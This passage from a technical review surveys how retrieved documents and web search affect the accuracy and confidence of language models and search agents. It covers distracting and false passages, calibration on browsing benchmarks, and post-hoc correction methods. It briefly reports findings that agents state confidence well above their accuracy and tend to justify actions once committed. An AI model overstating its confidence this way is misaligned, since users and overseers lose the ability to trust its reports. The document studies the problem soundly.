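A score of 0.9 means that the model would attempt an answer nine times out of ten when it should always refuse. Calculating the score takes little compute because the model only processes the prompt and does not write anything. The score measures willingness to answer, not confidence in any particular answer. A model that ignores the instruction and answers from memory also gets a high score, so Amiraz and colleagues use it mainly to rank passages for the same question.

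Some of the passages came from a search system, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the rest in four styles. For the bridge question, a "related topic" passage might give the opening year of another bridge in Sydney, and a "hypothetical" one might describe an imagined history in which the bridge opened in 1936. A "negation" passage would call 1936 a common misconception, and a "modal" passage would suggest that the bridge may have opened in 1936. On Llama-3.1-8B, modal passages were the most distracting of the four on average and related-topic passages the least. A passage that gives a wrong answer about the right subject is therefore more distracting than one that is only on a related topic, even when the wording expresses doubt.

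One of the paper's examples looks very much like copying. The question asks which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the gold passage gives the correct answer, *Honeysuckle Rose*. A second passage explains that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B, a small open model, still answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The second passage's distracting effect was 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B but only 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B, so the larger model evidently took into account that the passage called this belief wrong.

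Among passages without the answer, the ones a retriever ranked highest were the most distracting. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the results by relevance, made the problem worse by raising the average distracting effect near the top of the list. Passages' distracting effects also correlated strongly between models, so much of the effect comes from the passage itself.

To test whether the score predicts errors, Amiraz and colleagues added one distracting passage alongside the gold passage on Natural Questions. A passage with a score above 0.8 lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11.5 percentage points across seven models, while one with a score below 0.2 lowered it by 0.5 to 5.4 points. Those cutoffs compare scores between questions, so some high scores may belong to questions that the model would have answered from memory whatever it read. The experiment measured accuracy, so it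 does not show how confident the models were in their new mistakes.

In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) had earlier compared on-topic passages, which were high-ranking search results without the answer, with random passages from anywhere in Wikipedia. They used 10,000 Natural Questions queries and always included the gold passage. The table shows Llama-2-7B's accuracy when the gold passage was next to the question.

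| Passages added to the gold passage | On-topic, without the answer | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| 1 | 42.8% | 48.6% |
| 4 | 38.0% | 52.2% |
| 14 | 41.2% | 58.6% |

Within each row, both columns add the same number of passages, so the difference between them comes from the passages' content. On-topic passages lowered accuracy more at every number, which supports the idea that plausible text misleads more than random text. This comparison also measured only accuracy.

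In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) varied the plausibility of the wrong answer itself. They assembled 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer. They then altered that answer to different degrees, multiplying most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, shifting years by up to a century, and changing names slightly, substantially or comically. Models adopted the altered answer less often the further it was from the original.

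When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document, though the correct answer was 30 mg. The model switched to 45 mg when a document gave that dose, but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. Copying alone cannot explain this, since 300 is as easy to copy as 45. The answer must also have depended on how the document's figure compared with what the model had learned about doses. Wu and colleagues varied how plausible the figure was and recorded which answer the model chose, but not how its confidence in that answer changed with plausibility.

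### The amount of text

In the right-hand column of the Llama-2 table, one random passage reduced accuracy, but 14 surprisingly raised it slightly above the level with the gold passage alone. The gain was larger for MPT, an open model from 2023, whose accuracy rose from 21.5% to 29.3% with four random passages. In a test with four ordinary search results and no guaranteed gold passage, adding 15 random passages raised Llama-2's accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%. If irrelevant text helps a model answer correctly, it could conceivably also make the model more confident for good reason.

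Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, repeated the experiments and traced most of the benefit of adding random passages to the original settings. The original prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens and let the model refuse by answering "NO-RES", and the experiments cut off every reply after 15 tokens. These settings caused many errors even when the model had only the gold passage, and some of these errors became rarer as the prompt got longer. Llama-3-8B, for example, was right 14.6% of the time with the gold passage alone and 68.7% with 12 random passages added. With the gold passage alone, 73.6% of its outputs were placeholder text, such as a blank line to fill in.

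With a plainer instruction, the chat format the models expect and a limit of 100 tokens, the benefit of adding random passages disappeared. Llama-2 scored 81.3% with the gold passage alone and 78.9% with 14 random passages added, and Qwen-2.5-7B scored 87.1% and 86.8%. Mazuryk and colleagues also reproduced the harm from on-topic passages, but only under the original settings. The evidence that this harm persists in newer models comes from the accuracy losses in *The Distracting Effect*.

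Very long prompts can themselves make a model less accurate. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) isolated the effect of length by inserting text from Paul Graham's essays between the evidence and the question. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B got worse at solving the problems, even though they retrieved the evidence from the prompt almost as well until the input reached about 30,000 tokens.

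Adding documents can also make a model less likely to follow a false one. Wu and colleagues added four documents on similar subjects to the altered one. When GPT-4o had answered correctly without documents, it adopted the false answer 58.2% of the time with the altered document alone and 38.3% with all five. This result does not separate the effect of a longer prompt from the effect of the added documents' content.

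All these experiments varied the amount of text and mainly measured accuracy or the choice of answer. None tested whether confidence in an unchanged answer rises as irrelevant text accumulates. An experiment could test this by adding one, five and fifteen octopus passages to the bridge question and comparing the model's confidence in the answer 1932 each time.

### Weak and strong beliefs

*ClashEval* also tested whether models replace their answers more readily when they are less confident in them. For the models that allowed access to token probabilities, Wu and colleagues averaged the token probabilities of each closed-book answer, sorted the questions into ten bins by that average, and counted how often the model adopted the document's answer in each bin. Models adopted the document's answer less often when their closed-book answer was more probable. The slope of adoption rate against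 probability ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, depending on the model and subject. With the steepest slope, a model with a closed-book probability of 0.95 for 1932 would adopt 1936 about 25 percentage points less often than one with a probability of 0.40. With the shallowest, the difference would be only 5.5 points.

The relationship between a model's closed-book probability and how often it follows the document is a correlation, because Wu and colleagues did not change how strongly a model believed anything. Models probably have stronger beliefs about well-known facts, and an altered version of a well-known fact may look less plausible for reasons other than the strength of the belief. An experimenter could manipulate belief by training copies of the same model on a fact more or less often, and then show them the same false passage. Wu and colleagues did manipulate the wording of the prompt. GPT-4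 followed the document less often, and its closed-book probability made more difference, when it was encouraged to use its own judgment than when it was told to adhere strictly to the document.

A model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. GPT-4o's closed-book answers had a mean probability of 0.68, but only 47% were right. For Llama-3, the figures were 0.73 and 23%. A model that keeps its most probable answers when a passage contradicts them will therefore reject some correct passages along with the false ones.

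Wu and colleagues' token probability correction involves this trade-off. The system generates one answer closed-book and one with the document, then keeps the one with the higher average token probability. A calibrated version first converts each probability to a percentile among answers generated the same way, closed-book or with a document. The table compares the calibrated version with using no correction. The published rates give equal weight to cases where only the closed-book answer was right and cases where only the document was right, so the two error columns double those rates to show how often each error occurred among the cases where it was possible.

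| Model | Method | Accuracy | Adopted a false document over a right closed-book answer | Kept a wrong closed-book answer despite a correct document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No correction | 61.5% | 61% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | Calibrated correction | 75.4% | 21% | 17% |
| Llama-3 | No correction | 50.0% | 53% | 4% |
| Llama-3 | Calibrated correction | 64.9% | 22% | 38% |

The gain depends heavily on how often documents are false. For GPT-4o, the correction prevents about three times as many errors when the document is false as it adds when the document is right. It would therefore do more harm than good if false documents made up less than roughly a quarter of the disagreements in which one side is right. The correction adds more errors for Llama-3, probably because so few of its closed-book answers were right that even a high-ranking one was often wrong.

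The correction also provides indirect evidence about copying. Closed-book probabilities were spread almost evenly, while probabilities with a document were strongly skewed. After both were converted to percentiles, the system kept more closed-book answers, which suggests that answers written with a document generally had higher raw probabilities. Copying would produce this difference, but the comparison combines true and false documents, so part of it could come from the model being reasonably more confident when the document was true.

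### Signals inside the model

Researchers have also looked for explanations in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier parts of the prompt. In one example from Cuconasu and colleagues, Llama-2 gave an on-topic distracting passage far more attention than the gold passage and then answered wrongly. They also found that adding random passages roughly tripled the entropy of attention, meaning that attention was spread more widely. They suggested that this might explain the gains in accuracy, but did not claim to have shown it. Those gains largely disappeared under better settings, so there may be little left to explain. Attention entropy also differs from answer entropy, so wider attention does not mean that the model was less sure of its answer.

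Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure a model's confidence from its hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. Their method, *CTRLA*, uses this measure to decide when the model should search for documents. They told Mistral-7B to pretend to be either confident or unconfident, and gave it the same statements under both instructions. They then subtracted one set of hidden states from the other and extracted the main direction of the differences at each layer. When the model writes an answer, the method measures how far each token's hidden state points in that direction and averages the result over the layers. If the score for a token that adds new information falls below a threshold, the system runs a search.

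Human evaluators found that the signal correctly classified 47 of 50 answerable questions and 42 of 50 unanswerable ones. This is reasonable evidence that the direction tracks something related to knowledge. But the test varied only the questions, not the passages, so it does not show how the direction responds to a false or hesitant document. Because the direction comes from having the model pretend to be a confident person, it might also partly reflect an assertive style. If so, an encyclopedia passage, which is usually assertive, could raise the score without providing better evidence for the answer.

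When a low confidence score triggers a search, the model rewrites the uncertain part of its answer with the retrieved documents in the prompt. The published procedure then accepts the new text without checking its confidence score again, so the score only affects whether the system searches.

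## Confidence of agents that search the web

In single-pass RAG, a program sends the user's question to a retriever once, and the model answers from the retrieved text. A search agent lets the model write its own queries, read the results, and then either search again or answer. Several AI companies sell these agents as "deep research" products. Most studies of them measure stated confidence.

### Searching in a loop

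Let *h<sub>t</sub>* be the text in the prompt after *t* searches, starting with the question, so that *h*<sub>0</sub> = *q*. If the model's next query is *s<sub>t</sub>*, then

$$h_{t+1} = (h_t,\, s_t,\, R(s_t, D)), \qquad (\hat a, \hat c) = f(h_T),$$

where *R*, *D* and *f* are again the retriever, the collection and the model, and *T* is the number of searches before the model answers. With a single search that uses the question itself as the query, this is ordinary RAG.

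*T* can be large. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on difficult questions, and GPT-5 made about 22 searches per question with the better of two retrievers. Each search returned the first 512 tokens of each of five documents, so the model could have seen about 110 excerpts per question, some of them repeats.

An agent's choice of query also affects how strong the results are as evidence. Suppose an agent suspects that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1936 and searches for "Sydney Harbour Bridge 1936". It will probably find pages that mention both the bridge and the year, whatever the true opening date, so by Bayes' rule those pages should hardly change its confidence. An agent that counted each page as new support would become too sure of its first guess.

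Search agents can also be overconfident when a question has several clues. In one test question, the agent must identify a Chinese television drama from one clue about each of its three leading actors, such as the year one of them started acting and the home town of another's husband. An agent might find a drama that fits two of the clues, fail to check the third, and report high confidence because most of what it read supported its answer.

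### Calibration on browsing benchmarks

OpenAI's BrowseComp contains 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but short and easy to check. Models answer each question and state their confidence as a percentage. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents with tools had higher calibration errors than models on their own, both on BrowseComp and on its Chinese counterpart.

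Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) built *BrowseComp-ZH*, the Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp. They wrote 289 questions in Chinese and tested 15 models without search and nine products with search, all of which are now old. They measured calibration error as expected calibration error (ECE) with five bins. The table shows some of their results.

| System | Web search | Accuracy | Calibration error |
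|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 8.7% | 72% |
| DeepSeek product, standard mode | Yes | 4.8% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 23.2% | 59% |
| DeepSeek product, deep think mode | Yes | 7.6% | 65% |
| OpenAI o1 | No | 29.1% | 52% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Yes | 42.9% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 27.3% | 59% |
| Perplexity, research mode | Yes | 22.6% | 53% |
| Doubao, deep search mode | Yes | 26.0% | 61% |

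In the full results from Zhou, Leon and colleagues, calibration error averages about 67% for the 15 models without search and 49% for the nine products with it. These averages do not support their conclusion that search increases calibration error. They give the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose error rose from 59% to 65% when search was on. But the standard mode of the same product, which presumably ran DeepSeek-V3, had a lower error than DeepSeek-V3 had without search.

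Even DeepSeek-R1 probably became less confident when it searched. If confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, which is likely for systems this overconfident, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy. Adding the published ECE and accuracy then gives a mean confidence of about 82% without search and 73% with it. Confidence fell by about nine points, but accuracy fell by almost 16, so the gap between them grew. Zhou, Leon and colleagues suspect that unreliable pages displaced correct answers the model already knew. DeepSeek's product searched only once per question, so it was closer to single-pass RAG than to an agent.

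Comparing different products cannot isolate the effect of search, because the products differ in many other ways. OpenAI Deep Research and o1 differ in training as well as web access, and a product adds its own instructions, which outsiders cannot see. The testing also differed, since people typed questions into the search products by hand and copied out the answers, while the models without search received an extra instruction to answer from their own knowledge instead of refusing. Under the grading prompt, a reply that gave no confidence was recorded as 100% confident. Chen and colleagues add that the web and its search engines change constantly, so a later test of the same product may retrieve different pages.

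### Overconfident, but useful for ranking

Ou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseConf*, compared stated confidence with accuracy in DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They gave the models tools for searching and reading the web and tested them on BrowseComp. When DeepSeek-V3.1 stated a confidence of 90 to 94%, it was right only 53.33% of the time. The prompt probably made this overconfidence worse, because it told the models to assume every question had an answer and never to reply that they could not find one. An agent that had found nothing useful could express its doubt only through the percentage.

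Accuracy was close to zero when the model's stated confidence was below 70%. When stated confidence was above 95%, accuracy was more than double the model's overall accuracy, which was 30.49% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Stated confidence was therefore useful for choosing which answers to check first.

Ou and colleagues used this ranking by making the agent start again whenever its confidence fell below a threshold, up to ten attempts. They set the threshold on a separate collection of questions. If no attempt reached it, the system returned the answer with the highest confidence. For gpt-oss-120b, accuracy rose from 33.8% with one attempt to 52.1% with an average of 3.76. Taking the most common answer from ten attempts, more than twice as many, gave 47.5%. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved from 29.5% to 41.3%, compared with 36.7% for the most common of ten answers. Gains this large show that the agents' confidence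 was related to whether their answers were correct.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in agents that can ask the user for clarification. Their confidence consistently exceeded their success rate but was still useful for ranking attempts by how likely they were to succeed. The paper suggests that agents tend to justify an action once they have committed to it. In smaller search agents, confidence is much less useful for ranking answers. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DualStake*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on eight sets of questions and found an average AUROC of 0.581, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

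### The same agent with better or worse documents

A fairer test keeps the model and the questions the same and changes only what the agent can find. Chen and colleagues made this possible by replacing the live web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. They kept the 830 BrowseComp questions for which people had confirmed that the collection held enough evidence. They also added search results that were on topic but did not support the answer. Each agent answered the questions twice, once with BM25 and once with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a stronger retriever.

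| Model | Accuracy, BM25 | Accuracy, stronger retriever | Calibration error, BM25 | Calibration error, stronger retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.58% | 35.42% | 68.96% | 54.67% |
| o3 | 49.28% | 63.49% | 12.58% | 16.77% |
| GPT-5 | 55.90% | 70.12% | 13.50% | 9.11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.34% | 36.75% | 29.79% | 24.51% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.54% | 36.14% | 22.00% | 12.79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.54% | 33.01% | 29.28% | 21.63% |

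Better retrieval reduced calibration error for five of these six models. The exception, o3, became more accurate but less well calibrated, so its confidence probably rose more than its accuracy. Calibration error varied more between models than between retrievers. With either retriever, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-4.1's calibration error was at least three times as high.

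In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made retrieval worse on the same 830 questions by translating the supporting documents. The questions and answers stayed in English, but each question's documents were in one of 12 languages, including Swahili, Wolof and Yoruba. English was one of the 12, so some questions kept their original documents. All the agents in the table used the stronger retriever.

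| Agent | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, translated | Calibration error, original | Calibration error, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.89% | 11.93% | 34.64% | 42.56% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.07% | 15.18% | 42.50% | 57.45% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 38.55% | 17.95% | 36.18% | 45.90% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.70% | 42.29% | 11.94% | 19.42% |

Calibration error rose for all four agents, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large model from 2026. It also rose in a second version of the test that mixed the languages within each question's evidence, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro's error was 16.95%. The agents searched more often when the documents were in other languages, but found less. DeepSeek-V4-Pro retrieved 54% of the supporting documents, down from 73%.

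In every row, however, accuracy fell by more than calibration error rose. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 22 points of accuracy and gained 7.5 points of calibration error. If it was overconfident to begin with, its mean confidence must also have dropped, though by less than its accuracy. Qwen-2.5-7B showed a similar pattern when all its passages were unhelpful. The agents seem to lower their confidence when the search goes badly, but not by enough. Neither experiment includes the same agents without search, so they show the effect of worse retrieval but not whether searching itself raises confidence.

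### One model, with and without search

Xuan and colleagues ran a pilot study of that question with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters. In the first setting, the model answered from what it had learned in training. In the second, its prompt included instructions for using a search tool. In the third, it had also gone through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many questions and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. The reward depended on a correct answer and a proper format, with no penalty for misplaced confidence.

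They then repeated the comparison on mathematics problems with a different tool, a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition, and MATH-500 is a set of mostly easier problems. The table gives MCIP, with accuracy in brackets.

| Tool | Questions | Direct answer | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Natural Questions | 0.879 (15.5%) | 0.901 (34.3%) | 0.948 (43.1%) |
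| Search | HotpotQA | 0.859 (18.7%) | 0.911 (22.4%) | 0.967 (27.4%) |
| Code interpreter | AIME 2024 | 0.968 (12.2%) | 0.915 (4.4%) | 0.868 (18.2%) |
| Code interpreter | AIME 2025 | 0.968 (15.7%) | 0.904 (5.8%) | 0.879 (19.8%) |
| Code interpreter | MATH-500 | 0.971 (63.4%) | 0.913 (48.6%) | 0.890 (77.0%) |

The model became more confident in its wrong answers with search and less confident in them with the code interpreter. The increases look small because the model was already so overconfident. On HotpotQA, MCIP rose by 0.108 out of a possible 0.141.

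Xuan and colleagues calculated MCIP only on the questions that the model got wrong in all three settings, so MCIP could not rise merely because search corrected the least confident errors. That was a risk because the model missed about 85% of Natural Questions when it answered directly but only 57% after training.

The model may not have given the same wrong answer each time to a question in the fixed set. It might answer 1930 directly with a confidence of 0.85, then read a page about a different bridge and answer 1936 with a confidence of 0.95. Some of that rise could be reasonable if the page looked reliable. The pilot did not sort the retrieved passages by type, so it can't show how much of the increase was inflation in the strict sense. But search had failed to produce a right answer to these questions, so a user would have wanted the model's confidence to fall.

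The change from direct answers to the trained agent was statistically significant for both tools in Student's *t*-tests, which check whether a difference between two averages is larger than chance would explain. The paper gives no *p*-values and doesn't report whether the smaller steps were significant. This omission matters because the step from direct answers to prompted search is the one that changes only access to the tool and the instructions for using it. That step accounts for about a third of the total rise on Natural Questions and about half on HotpotQA. The rest came with reinforcement learning, which changed the model itself. Testing a model trained the same way without search would have shown how much of the remaining rise was due to training alone.

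Reinforcement learning doesn't always raise confidence in wrong answers, since MCIP fell when the tool was a code interpreter. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A faulty program often stops with an error message, which is a clear sign that something is wrong. A search engine nearly always returns some text, relevant or not, and the model may treat that text as evidence. The act of searching may also raise the model's confidence, regardless of the results.

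This explanation fits the results, but the pilot did not test it. The two tools were used on different kinds of questions, so the contrast could partly reflect how models judge their answers in mathematics and trivia. The code interpreter also made the prompted model less accurate, for example from 63.4% to 48.6% on MATH-500, and difficulty using the tool may itself have lowered the model's confidence. A direct test would keep the questions the same but have the search engine sometimes return no results or random pages.

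The pilot's search setting was probably also more controlled than the live web, because the trained agent's accuracies are identical to those in the paper's later experiments, which used a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018. All the models in the paper had between 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones may behave differently. They later trained agents with a reward that depends on both confidence and correctness.

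Xu and colleagues' results show how the choice of measure can hide the same effect. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to search, with a reward for correct answers only. Its average ECE fell from 0.633 to 0.518, while its accuracy rose from 13.7% to 37.0%. If confidence exceeded accuracy throughout, mean confidence also rose, from about 77% to 89%, and ECE fell only because accuracy rose more. AUROC dropped slightly, from 0.581 to 0.552, so the model's confidence also became a little worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

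### Asking for confidence before the answer

Most experiments ask for confidence after the agent has answered. Xu and colleagues also asked after every search, and compared the rating after the last search with the one after the answer. The agent had read the same documents at both points. In all four versions of Qwen2.5-7B that they tested without special calibration training, the rating before the answer had a lower ECE, though the rating after the answer had a slightly higher AUROC in some versions.

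To find out why, the researchers examined the model's hidden states while it solved problems from HotpotQA and a similar set. In every layer, a simple classifier predicted whether the answer would be correct more accurately from the hidden states at the earlier rating than from those at the later one. In cases with wrong answers, the researchers then replaced the hidden state at the earlier rating with the average from cases with right answers. This raised the first digit of the final rating by up to 0.363 on average. The same replacement at the last token of the answer raised it by at most 0.073.

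The final rating therefore depended more on the rating the model had already given than on the answer it had just written. The experiment may have caused part of this dependence by including the earlier rating in the prompt, since models tend to repeat what is in their prompts. An ordinary agent's prompt has no earlier rating. The lower ECE is more useful in practice, because it suggests that asking for a rating before the model commits to an answer gives a less inflated one.

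### Better judgments with search

Some studies report that search improves confidence judgments. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) removed the confidence labels from 300 sentences in reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and asked models to restore them. The scientists who wrote the reports had rated each sentence as low, medium, high or very high confidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right label 48.7% of the time without search and 89.3% with it, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 45.0% to 88.3%.

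These gains are large, but they are on a different task, judging how confident experts were in a claim. The study did not measure how confident the models were in their own choice of label, so the score would not show whether a model was certain of a wrong one. The IPCC reports are also public and print the label in brackets after the sentence, so a search for the sentence may have found the label. Lacombe and colleagues did not test for this, for instance by blocking the reports from the search results. In their other main result, longer reasoning without search made Gemini 2.5 Flash choose higher confidence labels than the experts had. Agents often reason at length between searches, so some of their overconfidence could come from the reasoning.

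Forecasting avoids the problem of a published answer, provided that the search excludes everything written after the forecast date. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, used 150 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, estimated the probability of "yes" at five points in the life of each market, with and without search. The models could not see the market price. The study compared each model's Brier score with that of the price at the time:

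$$\mathrm{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Brier}_{\text{model}}}{\mathrm{Brier}_{\text{market}}}.$$

A positive Brier skill score (BSS) means the model's forecasts were more accurate than the market's. Search improved the overall score of all ten models by 0.14 to 0.59, but the effect depended on the subject.

| Category | Models that search helped | Average change in BSS |
|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomics | 10 of 10 | +0.96 |
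| Sports | 10 of 10 | +0.39 |
| Financial markets | 5 of 10 | +0.07 |
| Science and technology | 4 of 10 | −0.03 |
| Politics | 3 of 10 | −0.08 |

The worst case was GPT-5.2 on politics, where its Brier score was almost equal to the market's without search and 48% higher with search. Lee and colleagues suggest that public web pages may contain less of the relevant information in some fields than in others. Search also made forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time point.

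BSS divides by the market's own Brier score, so the same improvement raises BSS more when the market is nearly certain and right. If search lowers a model's Brier score by 0.02, BSS rises by 0.2 when the market's score is 0.10, but by 1.0 when it is 0.02. This may explain part of the large gains just before markets closed, when prices were most accurate, although search is also likely to find the most useful news then. Each category has only 30 markets, and the study gives no confidence intervals, so the small average losses in politics and science could be due to chance.

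A forecaster that searches can also get a better Brier score and still be overconfident, because the new information may improve the score more than overly extreme probabilities worsen it. *TimeSeek* reports neither mean confidence nor confidence on the forecasts that turned out wrong, so its results are compatible with those of Xuan and colleagues. An agent can answer better with search and still be too confident in the answers that search failed to correct.

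## Correcting confidence without retraining the answering model

Many organisations that run a RAG system cannot retrain the answering model, because they rent it from another company or lack the data and computing power. They can still add programs around it that adjust its confidence after it has answered, withhold doubtful answers, or choose which passages it reads.

Most of these programs measure support, meaning whether the passage implies the answer, and not whether the answer is true. They can catch an answer that the model invented or got by misreading its passages, but they will accept one that it copied accurately from a false passage. For example, the false passage about the Sydney Harbour Bridge fully supports the answer 1936.

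### Rescaling uncertainty by passage support

Soudani and colleagues start with an existing uncertainty score *U* and multiply it by a factor that depends on the passage. Let *a*<sub>0</sub> be the closed-book answer and *a*<sub>1</sub> the answer with passages. The corrected score is

$$U' = (k_4 - \alpha)\,U, \qquad \alpha = k_1\,E(a_0, a_1) + k_2\,S(a_0) + k_3\,S(a_1),$$

where *E* estimates whether the two answers mean the same and *S* estimates how well the passage supports an answer. Both run from 0 to 1. The researchers chose the weights by trying many combinations on 300 validation questions from each dataset. They looked for weights that gave a high AUROC and also met their requirements for how uncertainty should change when a passage supports or contradicts an answer.

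Their best version measures support with MiniCheck, a model trained to check claims against documents. Its weights are *k*<sub>1</sub> = 0.05, *k*<sub>2</sub> = 0.05, *k*<sub>3</sub> = 0.90 and *k*<sub>4</sub> = 1.20, so the factor depends mostly on support for the new answer. The table applies these weights to the bridge question, using invented support scores.

| Passage | Closed-book answer | Answer with passage | Support for new answer | Factor |
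|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold (1932) | 1932 | 1932 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Gold (1932) | 1936 | 1932 | 0.95 | 0.345 |
| Counterfactual (1936) | 1932 | 1936 | 0.95 | 0.345 |
| Counterfactual (1936) | 1932 | 1932 | 0 | 1.15 |
| Relevant but insufficient | 1932 | 1934 | 0.10 | 1.11 |
| Irrelevant (octopus) | 1932 | 1932 | 0 | 1.15 |

When the model changes its answer to 1934 without support, the correction raises uncertainty by 11%, as intended. But the formula has no term for the possibility that a passage is false, so it cuts uncertainty by about two thirds both when a true passage corrects the model and when a false one misleads it. It also raises uncertainty when the model rightly keeps 1932 despite the false passage.

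Soudani and colleagues tested the correction on 3,000 questions from each of three datasets, using Llama-2-7B and documents retrieved by Contriever. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Its AUROC rose from 0.675 to 0.759 on Natural Questions, from 0.734 to 0.798 on TriviaQA, and from 0.638 to 0.725 on PopQA, which asks about people, places and other entities. Predictive entropy improved less, for example from 0.649 to 0.699 on Natural Questions.

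The quality of the support check matters. One alternative to MiniCheck compares the probabilities of the answer's tokens with and without the passage, and measures support by how many tokens the passage affected. With this check, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell slightly on all three datasets. This is unsurprising, because a passage can change a token's probability without supporting the answer.

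The correction can lower uncertainty by as much as 80% but raise it by at most 20%, which is often too little. In the same study, Mistral-7B's mean predictive entropy on PopQA fell from 1.51 without documents to 0.94 with irrelevant ones. Even the maximum factor of 1.20 would raise that only to 1.13. The limit also helps to explain why the correction did not improve semantic entropy on Natural Questions when a passage contradicted an answer that the model kept. Uncertainty rose, as it should, in 33.8% of these cases before the correction and 32.5% after it.

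The formula, which Soudani and colleagues call a calibration function, does not turn uncertainty into a probability. They evaluated it by AUROC, so the gains show that it ranks answers better. A system would still need labelled questions to find out how often answers with a given score are right. The method adds a modest amount of computation to the ten sampled answers that the uncertainty score already requires: a closed-book answer, a comparison of the two answers and two support checks.

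### Answering only some questions

A system can also use confidence to decide when to withhold an answer. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. Raising the confidence threshold usually lowers coverage and raises selective accuracy, so a medical service might choose a higher threshold than a writing assistant would.

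Joren and colleagues combine the model's confidence with a yes-or-no label for whether the context is sufficient. They fit a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability. Written as a prediction that the answer is right, it has the form

$$\Pr(\text{right}) = \sigma(w_0 + w_1 \hat c + w_2 s), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where *ĉ* is the model's confidence and *s* is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 otherwise. If *w*<sub>1</sub> were 4 and *w*<sub>2</sub> were 1, a sufficient context would count as much as an extra 0.25 of confidence. The system answers when the result exceeds a threshold. A confident answer can therefore get through without sufficient context.

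The sufficiency label comes from FLAMe, a model trained to rate text. It is smaller and cheaper to run than the Gemini rater used in the rest of the study. FLAMe rates the context in chunks of 1,600 tokens, and the whole context is labeled sufficient if any chunk is. Its labels matched the human labels in 87.8% of the 115 cases that had them. This procedure could wrongly label a context insufficient when the answer combines facts from two chunks, because neither chunk is sufficient by itself.

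Joren and colleagues measured confidence differently for open and commercial models. For open models, they sampled 20 answers per question and asked the model five times whether the answer was correct. That would have been too expensive with commercial models, so they asked those models for the two most likely answers with a probability for each, and kept the answer with the higher probability.

Adding the label raised selective accuracy by 2 to 10% over confidence alone for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. On HotpotQA, the gain was more than 10% for Gemma 27B when it answered only the questions with the highest scores, and more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of the questions. If these are percentage points, Gemini's gain is three or four more correct answers per 100 questions. Gemma gained nothing on Musique, where it was right only 18.4% of the time overall and the label's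 fitted weight was zero. Joren and colleagues suggest that a model needs reasonable accuracy before the label can help pick out its right answers.

The sufficiency label depends only on the context, not on the answer. If the model reads the gold passage but misreports the year as 1923, the label still counts in favour of answering, whereas MiniCheck would probably detect that the passage doesn't support that answer. Neither check would catch the false passage, which is sufficient context for 1936. If a retriever returns many false passages, a positive weight on sufficiency could therefore make the system answer more often when it should refuse. The regression can learn a lower weight, but only if its training examples include such passages.

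Zhou and colleagues use the closed-book answer as an alternative to the answer with passages. Their rule first measures the model's uncertainty without passages, *U*<sub>0</sub>, and then with them, *U*<sub>P</sub>. From *U*<sub>0</sub> and the change

$$\Delta U = U_P - U_0,$$

it infers whether the model knows the answer by itself, has gained it from the passages, or lacks it in both cases. The system then answers closed-book, answers with the passages, or applies a further uncertainty threshold to decide whether to refuse. The researchers selected all the thresholds on a separate set of questions. With the 16 samples per prompt that they used elsewhere in the study, the rule would need 32 generated answers for each question.

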